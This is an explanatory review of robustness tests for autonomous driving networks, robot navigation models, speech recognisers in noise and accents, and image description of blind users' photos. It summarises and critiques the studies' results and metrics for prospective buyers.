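Mallak and Maalouf ran closed-loop tests of driving networks in VISTA, a simulator that generates camera views from recordings of real drives. They described each condition by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Most of the networks learned to drive on a rural road on a dry summer day among cars. The researchers then changed one, two or three factors at once and ran 100 episodes in each condition. An episode lasted 6.7 seconds (200 steps at 30 images per second) and succeeded if the car finished it without colliding, leaving its lane or failing in a similar way.

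These are the average falls in success when a single factor changed:

| Change | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9% |

The direction of a change in conditions can matter as much as the type of change. Performance fell by 67.4% when a network trained at night was tested by day, more than twice the fall in the opposite direction. It fell by 84.6% from autumn to spring, but the autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf describe had learned from a single recording, so a lack of data may explain much of that fall.

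The effects of combined changes do not simply add up. If they did, moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night would reduce performance by 62%. The actual drop was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make edges visible again at night. In contrast, changing from spring to summer and from day to night reduced performance by 81.0%. A tester who has measured each factor separately therefore can't calculate performance on a wet city street at night, and any estimate may be too high or too low.

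The number of changes also predicted the result poorly, at least for the better networks. A convolutional network is an older design that processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which of them to relate to one another. The last three rows are for transformers that received features from large pretrained networks.

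| Network | No change | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer, one image | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, 16 images | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| With DINO features | not listed | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| With CLIP features | not listed | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| With BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

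The convolutional network passed every episode in its training condition but failed most of them after one change. The transformer with 16 images hardly got worse after the first change, which Mallak and Maalouf count as resilience, but it had already failed 39% of episodes without any change.

Two of the paper's conclusions about training data are weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14 raised the success rate by 11.8 percentage points, but that figure compares 5 spring recordings with 14 summer ones. With summer recordings in both cases, the rate rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Training in winter snow is also described in the abstract as the most robust choice when one factor changes, with a success rate of 98%. But only one condition in the paper's main test list differs from the winter training condition in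 a single factor, and it merely replaces cars with animals. With two factors changed, the winter-trained network succeeded in only 49% of episodes.

### The benefit and cost of pretrained features

DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large networks that other developers trained on huge collections of images. Mallak and Maalouf left them unchanged, used them to describe each patch of the camera image, and trained only a small transformer to turn those descriptions into driving commands. Averaged over all the changed conditions, this helped far more than extra recordings did:

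| Network | Mean success | Time per decision | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer from scratch | 57.2% | 17 ms | 0.2 m |
| With DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| With CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 0.9 m |
| With BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 33 m |

A car can't travel 33 m between steering commands, so BLIP-2 is too slow to use at that speed on comparable hardware. DINO gives most of the benefit with a small fraction of the delay. Mallak and Maalouf used a cluster of powerful data-centre processors, and a small robot's computer would probably be slower.

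The average of 88.5% also includes a much lower result. The network with BLIP-2 features succeeded in only 60.6% of episodes in the city on a dry summer day, compared with 84.8% in the city on a summer night. The lower daytime result is unexpected, and the particular streets in the recordings may matter more here than the label "urban". When the researchers added rural night driving to the training data, success in the city by day rose to 70.1%.

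Pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) degraded the input of seven indoor navigation systems in simulation. VLFM, which combines BLIP-2 with a depth-based map, kept an average of 94% of its normal success rate when its images were degraded, and low light changed its success rate by a couple of points at most. NaVid is also built on large pretrained networks but uses only a colour camera, and its success rate fell by about 29% in low light with camera noise. The depth sensor may therefore partly explain VLFM's result.

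The driving results come from small networks that learned from at most 14 recordings, so the order of the factors is probably more useful to a buyer than the exact size of each drop. The study also uses a single category for night, although real nights include both lit high streets and unlit lanes. The 7% drop for rain comes mainly from the changed image and is a poor guide to braking on a wet road. Each episode also lasts only 6.7 seconds. If failures are independent, a car in a condition with 88.5% success per episode would get through a full minute without failure only about a third of the time.

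### Real robots at four indoor sites and in a snowy car park

Guerrier and colleagues took their five models to real sites without retraining them. They used Spot, a four-legged robot that avoids obstacles by itself, and Bunker, a tracked robot that doesn't. GNM is the simplest of the models and learned from about 70 hours of driving. ViNT adds a transformer and learned from about 80 hours. NoMaD generates a path by gradually refining a random one, while NaviBridger starts the refinement from a learned first guess. CrossFormer can also control robot arms and drones. These are the average distances from the goal at the end of a run:

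| Site and robot | Route | GNM | ViNT | NoMaD | NaviBridger | CrossFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, Bunker | 3.7 m | 0.33 m | 0.40 m | 0.56 m | 0.63 m | 1.73 m |
| Stairs, Spot | 6.2 m | 1.00 m | 0.35 m | 0.46 m | 1.50 m | not tested |
| Row of doorways, Spot | 20.1 m | 0.91 m | 3.09 m | 7.97 m | 11.23 m | 10.56 m |
| Office loop, Bunker | 28.0 m | 9.49 m | 3.53 m | 7.22 m | 17.19 m | not tested |
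| Snowy car park, Bunker | 19.0 m | 1.12 m | 9.96 m | 10.76 m | 4.78 m | not tested |

Each model made ten runs in the office, three to five at the doorways and three at each of the other sites. Three runs are too few to show that a model rarely crashes, because a model that crashes on half its runs would still complete all three without a crash one time in eight.

Collisions were common even in the short corridor, where Bunker only had to drive straight towards a cardboard box. NoMaD and CrossFormer hit something in all three runs and NaviBridger in two. In the office, NaviBridger collided in nine of ten runs, GNM in five, NoMaD in two and ViNT in one. The obstacles included door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. Guerrier and colleagues blame training data with too few collisions and recoveries. That explanation is consistent with how errors compound, but they didn't test it by retraining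 a model with more such examples.

A collision ended the run, so it also affected the distance to the goal. In the office, GNM's distance averaged 9.49 m, with a standard deviation of 9.43 m. One would expect a spread that large if some runs almost reached the goal and others crashed early, in which case the average describes neither kind of run well.

The row of doorways tested whether the models could tell similar places apart. Spot had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left, passing two other open doors. NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in all five of their runs but ended about 8 m and 11 m from the goal on average. GNM ended within 1 m on average. Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the part of each network that encodes images caused the failures, but they didn't test this by swapping those parts between models. Similar places didn't always cause failures,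 since GNM, ViNT and NoMaD all managed a route with two identical staircases. A tester should include a route that passes a near copy of its destination, such as the same door one floor down.

GNM and ViNT, the only models that drove the corridor without a collision, also drove it with artificial motion blur or sun flare added to the stored map images. Both still ended close to the goal, but GNM detected its arrival in only one of three runs with one effect and two of three with the other, compared with all three on clean images. A map recorded on a bright afternoon may therefore be a poor choice for a robot that works in the evening.

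### Why "indoor" and "outdoor" are too broad

GNM ended much nearer its goal in the snow than in the office, while ViNT ended much nearer in the office. The pattern holds after adjusting for the routes' different lengths. GNM's remaining distance was 6% of the route in the snow and 34% in the office, while ViNT's was 53% in the snow and 13% in the office. A buyer could not have predicted these results from knowing only that a model had passed indoors or outdoors.

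The two models also failed for different reasons. GNM collided in half of its office runs, and an open car park has much less to collide with. ViNT signalled arrival in all three snow runs, although it was about 10 m from the goal on average. Describing a site by how close the obstacles are to the route, how many places look alike and how long the route is would therefore be more useful than labelling it indoor or outdoor. Three runs in one car park are too few to show which model is better outdoors. But GNM's averages at the four indoor sites range from 0.33 m to 9.49 m, and its outdoor average lies within that range, which is good evidence that indoor sites vary in difficulty.

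A navigation system can also fail when going from a building into the street, which separate indoor and outdoor tests would not reveal. *NavVerse* (2026) tested a model called Uni-NaVid in simulation, where it started indoors and had to find objects outside. It never left the building in 48% of these episodes. With step-by-step instructions, it still failed to get outside in 37% of episodes.

### Larger models that follow instructions

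Newer systems often use a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, so that a person can give the goal in words. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation*, tested several on the same small rover in a laboratory and on a campus:

| Model | Nine indoor tasks | Four outdoor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | 27% | 33% |
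| OmniVLA | 54% | 90% |
| Their own, older base model | 84% | 95% |
| Their own, newer base model | 94% | 98% |

The outdoor and indoor tasks differed, so the higher outdoor figures may not mean that outdoor navigation is easier. Outdoors, the rover had to follow a pavement or drive to a statue, a tree or a car. Some indoor tasks required it to choose between two chairs, or to go through a door, turn right and follow a hallway. In the same laboratory, OmniVLA succeeded in 90% of runs to the left chair and 20% of runs to the right chair, a larger difference than the one between its indoor and outdoor averages.

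Wang and colleagues ran a tougher test, running each of two systems 100 times in ten places, including laboratories, cafés, homes and a garden. JanusVLN turns images from a single camera directly into movement commands. It succeeded in 61% of runs in simulation and 22% on the robot, where it collided in 51% of runs. CLASH selects intermediate points from a panoramic image, and conventional software then drives the robot to them using a lidar map. It succeeded in 66% of simulated runs and 51% of real ones, with collisions in 7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLASH's better sensors could explain much of its lead.

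The real-world instructions were also harder than the usual simulated ones. Thirty of the 100 were vague or required the robot to retrace its steps. Based on the published rates, CLASH succeeded on 44 of the other 70 (63%), which is close to its simulated result, while JanusVLN succeeded on only 15 (21%). Harder instructions can therefore explain most of the drop for CLASH but almost none of it for JanusVLN. Neither system did noticeably better in homes, although most simulated environments are homes.

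The drop from simulation to reality can also be much smaller. In *Embodied-Navigator*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three systems 100 times each on a real robot and counted every human intervention as a failure. Their own system, TAMP-Nav, succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 66% in simulation. DualVLN fell from 64% to 53% and StreamVLN from 57% to 49%. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) reports a loss of about 19% in a combined score for success and path length, after fine-tuning on real data. Because the drop varies, a buyer can't predict real performance by subtracting a standard amount from a simulated score. A pooled result also can't replace separate indoor and outdoor results. TAMP-Nav's 100 runs included 80 indoors and 20 outdoors, so its overall 60% is compatible with any outdoor success rate from 0% to 100%.

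General-purpose models can now navigate in simulation without any navigation training. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 100 indoor tasks with a single simulated camera. At its highest reasoning setting, the model succeeded in 81.3% of runs, above the best published results for specialised systems, though most of those systems were tested on a larger set of tasks. Over six runs of each task, three at each of two reasoning settings, it completed 62 tasks every time, failed 8 every time and had mixed results on 30. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the model will succeed again on the same route. The study used no real robot, and the model could take up to 40 minutes per task, which would be too slow among people in a busy station.

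### Failures hidden by the success rate

Many of these tests count a run as a success if the robot stops within 3 m of its goal. By that measure, CrossFormer would have passed all its corridor runs, since it ended 1.73 m from the box, even though it hit something every time. The corridor route was only 3.7 m long, so a robot could have got within the limit by driving 75 cm. Guerrier and colleagues add that developers define success differently, some by the share of the route covered and others by the distance to the nearest stored image.

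One common refinement gives less credit for detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · L*_i / max(L_i, L*_i),

where S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L*_i is the length of the shortest route and L_i is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that reaches its goal after 30 m on a 20 m route scores 0.67 for that run. SPL still gives full credit for a short route that the user had told the robot to avoid. About 9% of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs at its highest setting strayed far from the route in the instructions. That may not matter in an empty simulated house, but it would if the instructions led a wheelchair round a flight of stairs.

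Comparing the robot's final image with the goal image can't replace measuring its position. In the snow, ViNT's and NoMaD's final images matched the goal image better than they had at the doorways, yet both models ended farther from the goal. Guerrier and colleagues think this is because outdoor scenes have more distinctive structure. A simpler explanation is that an open view changes slowly as the robot moves. A building 100 m away looks only 11% larger after the robot has driven 10 m towards it, while in a corridor 10 m can change the whole image.

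Wang and colleagues show how much the success rate depends on the rule for stopping. CLASH came within 3 m of the target at some point in 67% of its runs, stopped within 3 m in 51%, and in only 37% also stopped where the instruction said, for example outside a door rather than just short of it. A delivery robot that stops within 3 m of its target could still be on the wrong side of a locked door, so the buyer would need the 37% figure and the number of collisions.

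## Checking speech recognition in noise, echo and different accents

Many users will speak instructions to a robot, car or walking guide instead of typing them. Software then has to turn the sound into words before planning starts. If it transcribes "platform nine" as "platform five", the user ends up at the wrong train even if every later stage works perfectly.

Developers usually judge this software by its word error rate,

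(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words it replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the speaker actually said. "Take me to platform nine" has five words, so writing "five" for "nine" gives an error rate of 20%. Leaving out "me" also gives 20% and does no harm.

### Noise and distance

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the voice with that of everything else the microphone picks up:

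ratio in decibels = 10 · log₁₀(power of the voice / power of the noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the voice and the noise are equally strong. At 3 dB the voice has twice the power of the noise, and at 15 dB it has about 32 times the power.

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the speaker's distance from the microphone as well as on the noise level. The power of sound travelling straight from the mouth to the microphone falls with the square of the distance, so moving from 0.5 m to 2 m lowers it by 20 · log₁₀(2/0.5), or about 12 dB. If the noise stays the same, a ratio of 15 dB falls to 3 dB. Software that works in a phone on the user's chest may therefore fail in a robot that people address from 2 m away.

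A tester can measure the speech-to-noise ratio on site with a recorder that has its automatic level control switched off. The tester records the background alone, then records it again while the user speaks. If the second recording is D decibels stronger, the ratio in decibels is 10 · log₁₀(10^(D/10) − 1), where subtracting 1 removes the noise that is also in the second recording. For example, a difference of 6 dB means a ratio of about 4.7 dB.

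### Echo and competing voices

With echo, the speaker's own voice interferes with itself by arriving late from the walls and ceiling. Engineers describe a room by its reverberation time, RT60, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB (to a millionth of its power). A rough formula is

RT60 ≈ 0.16 · V / A,

where V is the room's volume in cubic metres and A is the area of its surfaces in square metres, multiplied by the share of sound they absorb. A furnished room of 50 m³ with an absorbing area of 16 m² has an RT60 of 0.5 seconds. A bare hall measuring 40 by 20 by 10 m, whose surfaces absorb 10% of the sound, has one of about 4.6 seconds.

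A syllable lasts roughly 0.2 seconds. In that time an echo fades by 24 dB in the furnished room but by less than 3 dB in the hall, so each syllable in the hall overlaps with the echoes of earlier ones. Stepping back from the microphone makes this worse, because the direct voice gets weaker while the echo stays about as strong.

Competing voices cause a different problem because they contain words and share the frequencies of the user's voice. The software may transcribe a station announcement correctly but add it to the user's request.

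### Error rates in six sound conditions

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, measured these effects for the British bank NatWest. In a quiet setting, ninety people read out questions about their spending, which gave 2,919 usable recordings. The researchers then used software to alter the recordings and ran them through eleven speech recogniser configurations.

| Condition | Change to the recordings | Word error rate |
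|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 6.0% |
| Echo | Simulated rooms with an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8% |
| Noise | Added noise, music or chatter, at ratios from 20 dB down to −5 dB | 11.8% |
| Telephone | Narrowed and compressed sound, as on a phone line | 12.9% |
| Overlapping speech | Added competing speakers, at ratios from 20 dB down to 5 dB | 20.0% |
| "Environment" | Simulated devices and compression combined with a quieter voice | 28.6% |

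Overlapping speech caused more errors than noise, even though its signal-to-noise ratios were never as bad. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how difficult speech recognition will be in a particular place, and a buyer should also find out what the noise consists of.

The name "environment" is misleading because the condition mainly simulates poor equipment and a weak voice, not a street or a station. The echo figure also applies only to fairly small or well-furnished rooms. The hall in the example above has an RT60 more than five times as long as the longest tested.

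Longer requests are more likely to contain a word error. If errors were independent, a five-word request would be transcribed correctly 73% of the time at a word error rate of 6.0%, and 19% of the time at 28.6%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same requests, so the actual percentages are probably higher.

Another benchmark, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), tests only echo. It compares five sizes of the recogniser Whisper on 1,600 recordings of people reading aloud, with and without added echo. The figures need caution, but the reported word error rate rose with echo from 29.0% to 31.3% for the largest model and from 54.9% to 70.4% for the smallest.

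The word error rates of 29% to 55% on clean speech are implausible because the character error rates in the same table are only 2% to 4%. Nearly every wrong word contains at least one wrong character, and English words average five or six characters including the space, so a word error rate of 55% should come with a character error rate of about 10% or more. All ten published word error rates also match whole numbers of recordings out of 1,600, which suggests that they are the share of recordings with any error. The paper also describes its room echoes as measured in one passage and simulated in another. It is reasonable evidence that echo makes speech recognition less accurate, but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

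### Accents

In the NatWest study, accent mattered much less than sound conditions for most recognisers. Haq and colleagues sorted the speakers into four groups by the accent they reported. In ten of the eleven configurations, the gap between the best and worst group was between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points, averaged over all six conditions. These rows include the exception:

| Recogniser | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English |
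|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 10.2% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second pieces | 12.8% | 13.3% | 22.2% | 12.9% |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 18.2% |

The first two rows come from the same model. It transcribed Scottish speakers about as accurately as the others when it received the whole recording at once, but its error rate for them nearly doubled when it received the sound in one-second pieces, as it might in an app that has to respond quickly. A buyer should test the live version of a product, because results from finished recordings can hide problems like this.

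Scottish speakers had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in five of the eleven configurations, so the study gives little support to the idea that a Scottish accent is generally hard to recognise. The "other British" group had the highest error rate in eight configurations, but that group has only about 20 people, from Wales, Northern Ireland, Yorkshire, Manchester and the Midlands. Its average is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would recognise a speaker from Wales.

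Accent errors often come from how people pronounce particular sounds. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) examined 200 errors by commercial recognisers on speech from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. When speakers shortened the group of consonants at the end of a word, the recognisers transcribed "next" as "neck" and "test" as "tess". A guide that accepts commands such as "next stop" should be tested with people who speak this way.

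### Errors in names and numbers

Speech recognisers often get wrong the words that matter most to a navigation system. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared eleven dictation systems on the same audio and found that they wrote names correctly less often than other words. In the NatWest study, the name of a common British shop was correct in only 56.3% of the transcripts that should have contained it, and it was written in 197 different wrong ways. Recognisers also sometimes wrote "sixteen" or "six" for 60, a mistake that would put a passenger on the wrong bus if the number were a bus route.

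Haq and colleagues also passed the transcripts to a language model, which had to turn each question into a database request. Even with clean sound, 21.9% of these requests were wrong. Across recognisers, word error rate predicted the share of correct requests well, with a correlation of −0.93, but it could be a poor guide in individual cases. With loud competing speakers, Qwen3-ASR with one-second pieces had a word error rate of 49.8%, yet 67% of the resulting requests were correct because most of its errors were filler words.

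For a guide, the more useful figure is the share of spoken destinations that the system gets right. A tester can measure it with the actual list of streets, shops and platforms, including pairs that sound alike.

### Rankings that change in noise

The best recogniser in a quiet room may not be the best in a station. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared two designs for deciding whether a spoken sentence expressed a positive or a negative opinion. In one, a recogniser transcribes the speech and a language model works from the text. In the other, a single model processes the sound directly.

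Accuracy scores from clean sound can lead a buyer to choose the worse system for a crowded place. In clean sound, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which processes sound directly, was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a combination of Whisper and the language model Qwen2.5. With added chatter at 0 dB, Gemini fell to 80.2%, while the combination fell only to 85.8%.

This result comes from one task with synthetic voices, and Google has since released much newer models. But a second study, *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), found a reversal with real speech, using recordings of three people with different accents discussing research papers. On the Chinese speaker's recordings, CrisperWhisper had the lowest error rate of three recognisers in clean sound, at 4.4%, but the highest with added white noise, at 27.7%. Phi-4 and OpenAI's Whisper service had error rates of 15.0% and 21.1%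 with the noise.

CrisperWhisper remained the best of the three in noise for the Australian and Indian speakers, so the reversal depends on a single speaker. Its scores on clean audio may also be too favorable, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting its output. They give the noise level as −10 dB without explaining what it is relative to, which makes the result hard to compare with others. Playing the Australian recordings 1.5 times faster raised CrisperWhisper's error rate from 5.1% to 25.6%, a larger increase than the noise caused, so a test should include fast speech.

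### Transcribing first or processing sound directly

Billa's result might suggest that systems which transcribe first are safer in noise, but a larger comparison points the other way. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, had simulated callers phone twelve automated agents about flights, staff matters and computer problems. A task counted as complete only if the agent left exactly the right entries in a database. The researchers then repeated 90 of the 213 tasks with a French accent, with café noise, and with both. The café noise was apparently at the software's default ratio of 15 dB. These are the changes in the share of completed tasks, in percentage points:

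| System | Accent | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven that transcribe first | −10.2 | −10.4 | −18.4 |
| Average of three that process and produce sound directly | −0.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| Nova-3 transcript, then GPT-5.4 | −14.4 | −19.9 | −31.4 |
| Scribe transcript, then Gemini 3 Flash | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, processing sound itself | −15.2 | −0.4 | −10.4 |

Systems that process sound directly did better on average, but the last two rows show that the design alone doesn't determine how well a system does. Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 points lower with the accent when it processed the sound itself, but almost no lower when it worked from a transcript by the recogniser Scribe. The two systems also ran on different software, so the transcript may not explain the whole difference. Still, a good recogniser can evidently make a system that transcribes first about as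 robust as the direct ones.

Across the seven systems that transcribe first, those that got names, dates and codes right more often also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. All three direct systems became worse at timing their replies in noise. A late reply can be as bad as a wrong one if a walker has already passed the turning.

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested only direct systems, so their results can't show which design is better. They do show that direct processing gives no general protection against accents. On 114 shopping tasks, these are the shares that each company's system completed:

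| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With other accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With noise, accents, interruptions and stray remarks | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. Its score fell by 11 points with accented speech in Ray and colleagues' study, but did not measurably fall with the French accent in EVA-Bench. Ray and colleagues used five different voices, including ones with Bengali and Sichuan accents, and told the speech generator to make one of the five sound far away. Part of the loss may therefore come from distance or manner of speaking. Even so, a system that handles one foreign accent well may not handle another.

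The steady background noise in τ-Voice was about 15 dB quieter than the voice, the same ratio as for the speaker at 0.5 m in the earlier example. Neither study is good evidence of how well a robot would recognize speech from 2 m away in the same noise, where the ratio would be 3 dB. The different noise levels may also partly explain why Billa, who tested ratios down to 0 dB, found the opposite.

### Microphone placement

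Better microphone setups can remove much of the problem before the sound reaches the recogniser. Halving the distance to the mouth raises the direct voice by 6 dB. Using several microphones side by side can also help, because sound from one direction reaches them at slightly different times. Software can shift the recordings to line up the user's voice, then add them. With four microphones and unrelated noise in each, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 10 · log₁₀(4), or 6 dB, the same as halving the distance. The gain is smaller if the noise comes from the same direction as the voice.

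Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, put a cheap ring of four microphones on top of a small mobile robot. Their software uses a more elaborate method to separate sounds by direction. A camera tracks where the person is, and the robot selects the channel that faces them. In a laboratory, one person spoke Japanese from about a metre away, and the researchers counted wrong characters:

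- 6.71% in quiet, whether the robot stood still or kept turning
- 7.18% with loud background noise from loudspeakers
- 7.87% with a hand-held microphone and no robot

Noise added less than half a percentage point, far less than in the other studies. But the researchers don't give the noise level and publish figures for only one speaker. The hand-held microphone also did worse than the robot, which is unexpected at such close range, so differences this small may be due to chance.

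The team then ran the system for six days at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, in an echoing pavilion that about 7,300 people entered. They report that it recognised speech in most cases, but they collected no data there for privacy reasons. It missed people who spoke quietly and some who turned to talk to a second robot, whose microphones were not in use. A site test should include both behaviours, because a microphone that favours one direction is likely to do badly with a user who faces another.

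### Synthetic voices and added noise

Almost all of these results come from sound that researchers partly created by software:

| Study | Voices | Noise or echo |
|---|---|---|
| Haq and colleagues | 90 real speakers | Added by software |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 real speakers | Added by software |
| Goswami | Real readers | Echo added by software |
| Billa (noise test) | Synthetic | Added by software |
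| Bogavelli and colleagues | Synthetic | Added by software |
| Ray and colleagues | Synthetic | Added by software |
| Lala and colleagues (laboratory test) | 1 real speaker | Played through loudspeakers |

Adding noise to finished recordings lets researchers compare recognisers on identical speech, but it leaves out how people behave in noise. They raise their voices, which improves the speech-to-noise ratio but also changes how their vowels sound. They may lean towards the microphone, or turn away to look for a sign. The method also leaves out some effects on the equipment. Wind and rubbing clothes can overload the microphone, and the phone's noise reduction may cut off quiet words. If the noise is added to a single finished channel, the test can't show whether a group of microphones could separate it from the speech by direction. Real recordings could therefore give better or worse results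 than these tests, and none of the seven studies measured the same speakers both ways.

Synthetic accents have a similar weakness, because they may be milder or more regular than real people's accents. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative only. Recordings of real users would also contain hesitations, local place names and switches of accent or language halfway through a sentence.

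A buyer can record such speech at the site with the product's microphone in its normal position, once when the site is quiet and once when it is busy. The speakers should have the accents of the expected users and stand at the distances those users would. The test should run through the finished app, because *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that the way an app detects speech can determine whether quiet words reach the recogniser. For every request, the tester should note whether the app chose the right destination, asked the user to repeat it or started directions to the wrong one. Repeating a request takes a few seconds, but a blind passenger may not discover a wrong destination until the train has left.

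## Checking reliability for different users and pedestrians

Users can differ from the people a developer tested with in more than accent. Some can't see what their camera is pointing at, some take very short steps or none at all, and some can't get over a kerb. Cars and delivery robots also have to detect passers-by, who vary in height, posture and much else. An average success rate can hide a high failure rate for one group of people, just as it can for one kind of place.

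### Photographs taken by blind people

A blind person usually can't check the screen and retake a photo that is blurred or cuts off half a sign, as a sighted person would. Blind people's photos are therefore more often blurred, tilted or badly framed than the internet photos from which most image models learn.

Blur destroys small print first and may leave large letters readable. Bad framing can remove information with no sign that anything is missing. If the edge of the photo cuts off the last digit of "Platform 12", the photo shows a legible "Platform 1".

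In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how such faults affect automatic descriptions of packaged goods. They used photos that blind people had taken for the public collection VizWiz, and kept only those that at least three of five sighted people could describe. The final set had 729 photos without faults and 1,130 with an obvious fault. Four models described each photo, and the researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand without knowing which model had written them. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety and contained no serious invented details.

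| Fault | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All photos with faults | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

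GPT-4.1 was wrong on 25.1% of the faulty photos, about 17 times its 1.5% error rate on the good ones. Most of the sighted people could describe the faulty photos, so the models probably misread information that was still there. Better training could, in principle, help.

The paper also states that blur cuts the odds of a correct description by 88%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so accuracy can fall by much less than 88%. For GPT-4.1 and a simple package, the same calculation implies that accuracy falls from about 97% to 82%.

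Llama and Molmo did equally well on good photos, but Molmo did much worse on rotated ones, a difference that the first row of the table doesn't show. For a sign on a wall, an app can avoid most of the problem by using the phone's accelerometer to find which way is up and turning the image before passing it to the model.

The study provides almost no evidence about lighting. Darkness, glare or an obstruction was the only fault in just 12 photos, so the researchers left these faults out of their statistical analysis. The study also covers packages, not signs or streets, and newer models may do better. Still, it is good evidence that testing an app with photos taken by sighted staff can greatly overestimate how well it will work for blind customers.

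### Twelve people with low vision outdoors

People with low vision can check some of an app's output by sight. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an iPhone app that highlights 21 kinds of outdoor object in the live camera image. Twelve people with low vision, aged 25 to 88, used it on their own walks for about a week and filled in a daily survey. They reported no falls or injuries, and each participant's median rating of the app's accuracy was at least 3 out of 5.

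Most of the reported errors involved the ground. After rain, the app highlighted puddles in the road as pavement and missed a darkened kerb. Under trees, it misidentified sunlit patches of grass as pavement. It recognised only part of a red-brick crossing and missed one with yellow stripes. Two participants saw it highlight a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. It also missed objects at unusual angles, such as a traffic cone lying on its side or a bicycle coming straight towards the user.

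A separate test on street photographs shows the same pattern. The app's recognition model missed 17% of cars and 25% of pedestrians, but 70% of sewer drains and 79% of crossings. These figures may overstate the danger in use, because the app analyses about 25 images a second and has many chances to find a crossing as the walker approaches. To protect privacy, Wu and colleagues didn't store the camera images, so the error rate on the walks is unknown.

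Users found these errors hard to check because many lasted only a moment. Someone who doubts the description of a photo can take another photo, but a highlight that flickers for a few frames is gone before the user can look again. All twelve participants found errors by comparing the screen with what they could see, so their error reports and accuracy ratings reflect only the errors they could see well enough to notice.

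Two participants believed that the app would recognise objects better if they selected fewer kinds, so they switched some off. The software appears to run the same recognition model whatever the user selects, in which case they lost warnings without improving recognition. Two participants, including one of these, set the background so dark that the screen went black and thought the app was broken, and one of them left it like that for three days.

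Twelve people are too few to estimate how often any of this would happen among customers, though enough to show that it can.

### Routes for blind people and wheelchair users

The right route depends on who is travelling. A low barrier across a path may force a walking robot to make a small detour, put a blind person at serious risk and stop a wheelchair user completely. The camera image is the same in all three cases, so a model that doesn't account for the user will give some users the wrong answer even if it recognises every object.

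In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested navigation for different users in scenes rebuilt from videos, to which they could add obstacles. For blind people, wheelchair users and humanoid robots, a model had to write an instruction, and it succeeded only if every required part was right. For a blind user, these parts included the number of steps, the clock direction, any warning and the decision to stop if the way was blocked. For drones and four-legged robots, the model had to produce movements that reached the goal without a collision.

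The first two columns of results show the worst and best of seven fairly small open models on 1,931 routes. The researchers tested the two commercial models on 200 of those routes.

| User | Worst open model | Best open model | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind person | 11.8% | 43.6% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| Wheelchair user | 0.4% | 34.7% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
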